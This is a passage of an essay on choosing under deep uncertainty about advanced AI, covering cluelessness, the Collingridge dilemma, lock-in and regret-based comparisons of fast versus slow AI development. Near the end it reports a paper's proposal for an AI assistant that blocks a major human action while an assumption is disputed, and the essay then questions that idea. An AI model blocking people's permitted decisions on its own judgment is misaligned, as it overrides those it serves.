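An outcome can depend on a choice even when nobody can use that choice to steer it, as in Vinge's comparison with an avalanche. Suppose a skier above a village can give the snow one of two pushes. One gives the village an 80% chance of survival and the other gives it 20%, so its survival depends on the choice by 60 percentage points. If the skier picks the better push with probability g, the village survives with probability 0.2 + 0.6g. Tossing a coin gives 50%. The skier's judgement therefore adds

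gain over a coin toss = dependence × (g − 0.5)

When g is 0.5, the gain is zero, no matter how much depends on the choice. The gain is 6 points when g is 0.6 and 30 points when the skier is certain to be right. A skier whose g is 0.4 because of a mistaken theory of avalanches does 6 points worse than the coin.

The strong unpredictability claim means that g is exactly one half for everything after the singularity. The weaker versions allow g to be a little higher, and they are compatible with the human-choice claim. When a decision matters a great deal, even slightly better judgement than a coin toss is worth having.

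People also need to know which outcomes are good. Vinge asked what we would want if we could tailor the singularity to our most extravagant hopes, and found the answer troubling. One possibility was immortality, but he thought a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it once was.

### Cluelessness about distant effects

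Philosophers have met the same problem outside AI. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman worried that any act may have remote effects like this, far larger than those anyone can foresee. If so, people who judge acts by their total consequences can never tell which act is right.

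Even ordinary acts can have consequences that nobody can foresee. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and if one of them conceives a child that day, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg. A different person is then born, and everything that person does is partly a result of helping the old lady.

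These effects don't fade over time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. They don't cancel out either. If an act has n later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. After 10,000 such effects, the total is on average about 80 units from zero, so if helping the old lady was worth one unit, it hardly changes the total.

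So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better in the end. Greaves thinks this leaves the decision unchanged. For every story in which helping her produces a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. The two stories deserve equal probabilities, so they cancel out when we compare the expected value of the options, and the foreseeable benefit of helping decides the matter.

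This reply relies on a principle of indifference, which tells people to give two possibilities equal probability when they have no evidence favouring either. Lenman rejects the principle, and careless use of it does lead to contradictions. Suppose a friend is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves answers that the principle can fail for books and still hold for a coin you know nothing about, and that the case of the old lady is like the coin. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can prove the principle but argues that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

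Greaves is more worried by what she calls complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Outside funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these arguments are not mirror images, so we can't assume they cancel out, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

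Slowing down AI looks like such a case. It would give researchers more time to make models safe, but it might also let a government that cares less about safety take the lead. These effects work through different mechanisms and are supported by different evidence.

A common reply is that unknown effects give no reason to act either way, so people should rely on the effects they know about until someone shows that another estimate is better. This works well for the old lady and fairly well for the bed nets, where the known benefit is a child's life. It helps less with AI, because some known considerations favor acting and others count against it.

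The dispute is still open. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critics of a newer argument, that people are unaware of many of the consequences that matter and so can't weigh them at all. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the competition drew 76 essays, and the judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000 because the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. One of the three judges, Anthony DiGiovanni, had written the argument being criticized, so their verdict is weak evidence that it is sound.

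All of this concerns the sum of consequences over the whole future. The problem is milder for most people who make decisions about AI, because they care mainly about the next few decades. But it remains if a few years of AI progress could bring as much change as a century used to.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that arises well within a human lifetime. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

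Chlorofluorocarbons followed this pattern. Chemists developed them around 1928 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. A government could have banned them then at almost no cost, but it would have had no reason to. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. By then, manufacturers around the world were putting them in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments eventually agreed to phase them out, but scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

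*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that once the harms of AI become visible, past commitments and institutional inertia may make meaningful correction impossible. The ozone case suggests that late correction can be possible, but that decades of damage can remain. In that case, governments had time to act because the damage grew slowly.

Speed makes the dilemma worse. Suppose a technology's effects take 5 years to show, and after 15 years people depend on it too heavily to change it. They have 10 years to act on what they have learned. If everything happens ten times faster, they have one year, and many legislatures take longer than that to pass a major law.

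The situation is even worse if only adoption speeds up. The technology then becomes entrenched after a year and a half, but its effects still take five years to show, perhaps because they concern how children grow up. People depend on the technology three and a half years before they know what it does, so they have no opportunity to make an informed change.

Haste can also make decisions worse. Forethought imagined a century of history compressed into a decade. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

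AI could also ease the dilemma, because it could help researchers detect effects sooner and because software is often easier to change than factories or roads. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it in an afternoon. Forethought expects superintelligent advisers to help with some decisions, so people can leave those decisions until later. But it thinks others, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance. That seems right, since rivals will bargain more readily before they know who will come out ahead.

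Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, even if other technologies promised more. He recommended this instead of better forecasting, and it requires less foresight than predicting all of a technology's effects. But it still requires some, because people have to judge in advance which mistakes they could undo.

### Lock-in

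The mistakes that are hardest to undo may also be the easiest to foresee. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when people go from being quite uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run to being much less uncertain. By this definition, lock-in makes the future more predictable, so if advanced AI caused lock-in, the world after the singularity could be easier to forecast than ours.

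Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, describes how this might happen. A dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AI to understand and enforce it. It gives this AI authority over the machines that serve as soldiers and police, and stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. If later versions drift from the founding aims, the government can reload the original version and consult it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

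MacAskill argues that the effects of what people do now may last, even though history has been in constant flux, because a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles in one slot. Rulers have lost power partly because they die, can't choose their successors' values and face inventions they didn't expect. But digital minds need not age, designers could choose the values those minds have, and the supply of disruptive inventions might run out.

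He also argues that rulers would not need to secure permanent power at the start. A government that was secure in power for 10 years could use that time to secure its power for 20 more, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

But repeated success isn't enough for a regime to last forever. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in each of these doubling periods. It has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of falling instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. For that to happen, its rulers would have to keep getting better at holding power against threats that nobody had met before.

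MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, where variance measures how widely the possibilities are spread. He thinks most of that reduction will come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, though he is not confident that the events he describes will occur.

Lock-in has long been a contested part of the case that this century matters unusually much. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* admitted that its earlier discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and his co-authors have since supplied a detailed argument, but part of it depends on a technique that doesn't yet exist for making the enforcing AI keep its aims reliably for a very long time. Developers can't guarantee that for today's models. The AI would also have to apply old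 rules to things the rules' authors never imagined. Consulting the AI's original version would show how that version would judge the new case, but not whether the rules' authors would have agreed.

Even if something is certain to last, people may be wrong about whether it is good. MacAskill suggests that if the United States goes on to lead in superintelligence, America's founders may already have shaped the distant future by writing liberal values into the Constitution. The same document barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amending that clause before then.

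Extinction seems the clearest example of a lasting and foreseeable effect, but even this depends on a forecast. MacAskill thinks that if people died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe. If he is right, preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives here, and its very long-run value would depend on whether humans would do better than their replacements. It would still matter enormously to the people alive now.

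### Two courses and their regrets

An example with invented numbers shows how someone might choose without knowing what advanced AI will be like. Society can develop AI at full speed or more slowly, and the AI will turn out to be either benign or dangerous.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | −100 |
| Slower | 7 | 5 |

Going slower loses 3 points if AI is benign, because the benefits arrive later. If AI is dangerous, the extra time lets people discover the danger and avoid disaster.

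The regret of a choice is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best choice in the same circumstances. Going full speed has a regret of 0 if AI is benign and 5 − (−100) = 105 if it is dangerous. Going slower has a regret of 3 if AI is benign and 0 if it is dangerous. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will therefore go slower, and doesn't need to know how likely danger is.

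Someone who prefers expected values does need a probability. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the two courses are equally good when

10(1 − p) − 100p = 7(1 − p) + 5p

which gives p = 3/108, or about 2.8%. Above that, the slower course is better. Reasonable people fall on both sides of this line. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

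The answer also depends on how much going slower reduces the payoff when AI is benign. If the reduction is d points and the other payoffs stay the same, the courses have equal expected payoffs when p = d/(d + 105).

| Cost of delay if AI is benign | Chance of danger at which the courses tie | Course with the smaller maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | Slower |
| 3 | 2.8% | Slower |
| 15 | 12.5% | Slower |
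| 50 | 32% | Slower |
| 200 | 66% | Full speed |

Someone who expects benign AI to cure most diseases within a few years would use one of the lower rows, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a real decision whose consequences cannot be foreseen, namely whether governments should sign the treaty that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes to halt AI development. If they wrongly refuse, the result could be human extinction, whereas if they wrongly sign, they lose economic, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that stay out or cheat.

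Cheating matters because the slower course gets its 5 points only if it prevents the disaster. If rivals would build the dangerous AI anyway, both courses score −100 when AI is dangerous, and the slower one still scores 3 points less than full speed when AI is benign. Going slower alone would then never be better than full speed.

Suppose the strong unpredictability claim is true, and nobody has any idea which course is more likely to end in disaster. Each course then has the same chance q of an outcome worth −100, and otherwise leads to an outcome worth 10. Both have an expected value of 10 − 110q. Both also have the same largest regret, 110, because either could fail when the other would have succeeded. This illustrates Bostrom's argument with numbers, since neither method favours either course even though everything may depend on which one people choose. The original table favours caution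 only because it was built on the assumption that going slower would help.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Many people would refuse to give a single figure for the chance that AI is dangerous. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person who refuses should hold a range of probabilities instead. Suppose someone's range is 1% to 20%. At 1%, full speed scores 8.9 and the slower course 7.0. At 20%, full speed scores −12 and the slower course 6.6. Greaves considers a liberal rule, which forbids an option only if another is better at every probability in the range, and a restrictive rule, which forbids an option if another is better at any probability in the range. The liberal rule permits both courses and the restrictive rule forbids both, so neither helps this person choose.

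The regret method does give an answer, but it depends on which possibilities people put in the table. Suppose somebody adds a third, in which AI is benign but a slowdown lets a dictatorship take over the world. In that case, full speed has a value of 10 and the slower course has a value of −120. The maximum regret is now 130 for the slower course and 105 for full speed, so the method selects full speed. It would do so even if the new possibility had a one-in-a-million chance, because the method does not use probabilities.

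Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a more practical approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first deciding how likely each one is. If the plan fails in some of them, the analysts look for what those futures have in common. Then they revise the plan, often by adding warning signs to watch for and steps to take if those signs appear, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

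RAND has used this method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's long-term plan was vulnerable to a combination of lower rainfall, smaller water imports and less rain soaking into the ground. People could see that the plan needed a response to this combination without agreeing on how likely it was.

In the AI example, a revised plan might be to go slower but prepare to speed up if a dictatorship starts to pull ahead. If this plan is worth 6 when AI is benign and 0 in the other two cases, its largest regret is 10, far below 105 or 130. But I could have chosen any numbers for this plan. It also works only if people can see in time that a rival is pulling ahead, which requires ways of checking on each other that they mostly lack.

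The method also needs a model of how choices lead to results, even though it doesn't need agreed probabilities. Water engineers know roughly how rainfall turns into groundwater, but nobody has a comparable model of a society with superintelligence. A plan that passes every test may also fail in a future that nobody thought to include.

Some researchers have applied this thinking to AI policy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the resources to act early and scale up their response, adjust rules quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds suited to systems whose parts interact in complicated ways. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) deals with decisions in which people dispute the aims, feedback comes late and mistakes are hard to reverse. It argues that people should judge such decisions by the quality of the reasons available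 at the time, because a good result may be luck. The AI assistant it proposes would block a major action while an assumption that the action depends on was still in dispute.

Blocking an action is also a choice, however, and so is following most advice to keep options open. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists several ways to keep them open, including preventing autocracy, making commitments explicitly temporary and slowing the intelligence explosion. Each is a bet that people will learn something useful in the meantime, that the options will still be there, and that whoever decides later will decide at least as well as people would now.

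The payoffs in the original table show how much the learning could be worth. If the chance of danger is 10%, the slower course has an expected value of 6.8. People who could find out beforehand which kind of AI was coming would go at full speed when it was benign and slowly when it was dangerous, which raises the expected value to 9.5. The information is therefore worth 2.7 points. A pause that reliably produced it could be worthwhile if the delay lowered the expected value by less than that, but a pause in which nobody learned anything would only be a loss.

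Temporary measures can also outlast their planned end. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years. It still expires every April unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament always has. A worldwide limit on AI would need inspectors with wide powers over computing, and a government might find those powers too useful to give up when the limit ended. Waiting doesn't keep every option open either. About 60 million people die each year, and if faster progress would have saved some of them, no later decision can bring them back.
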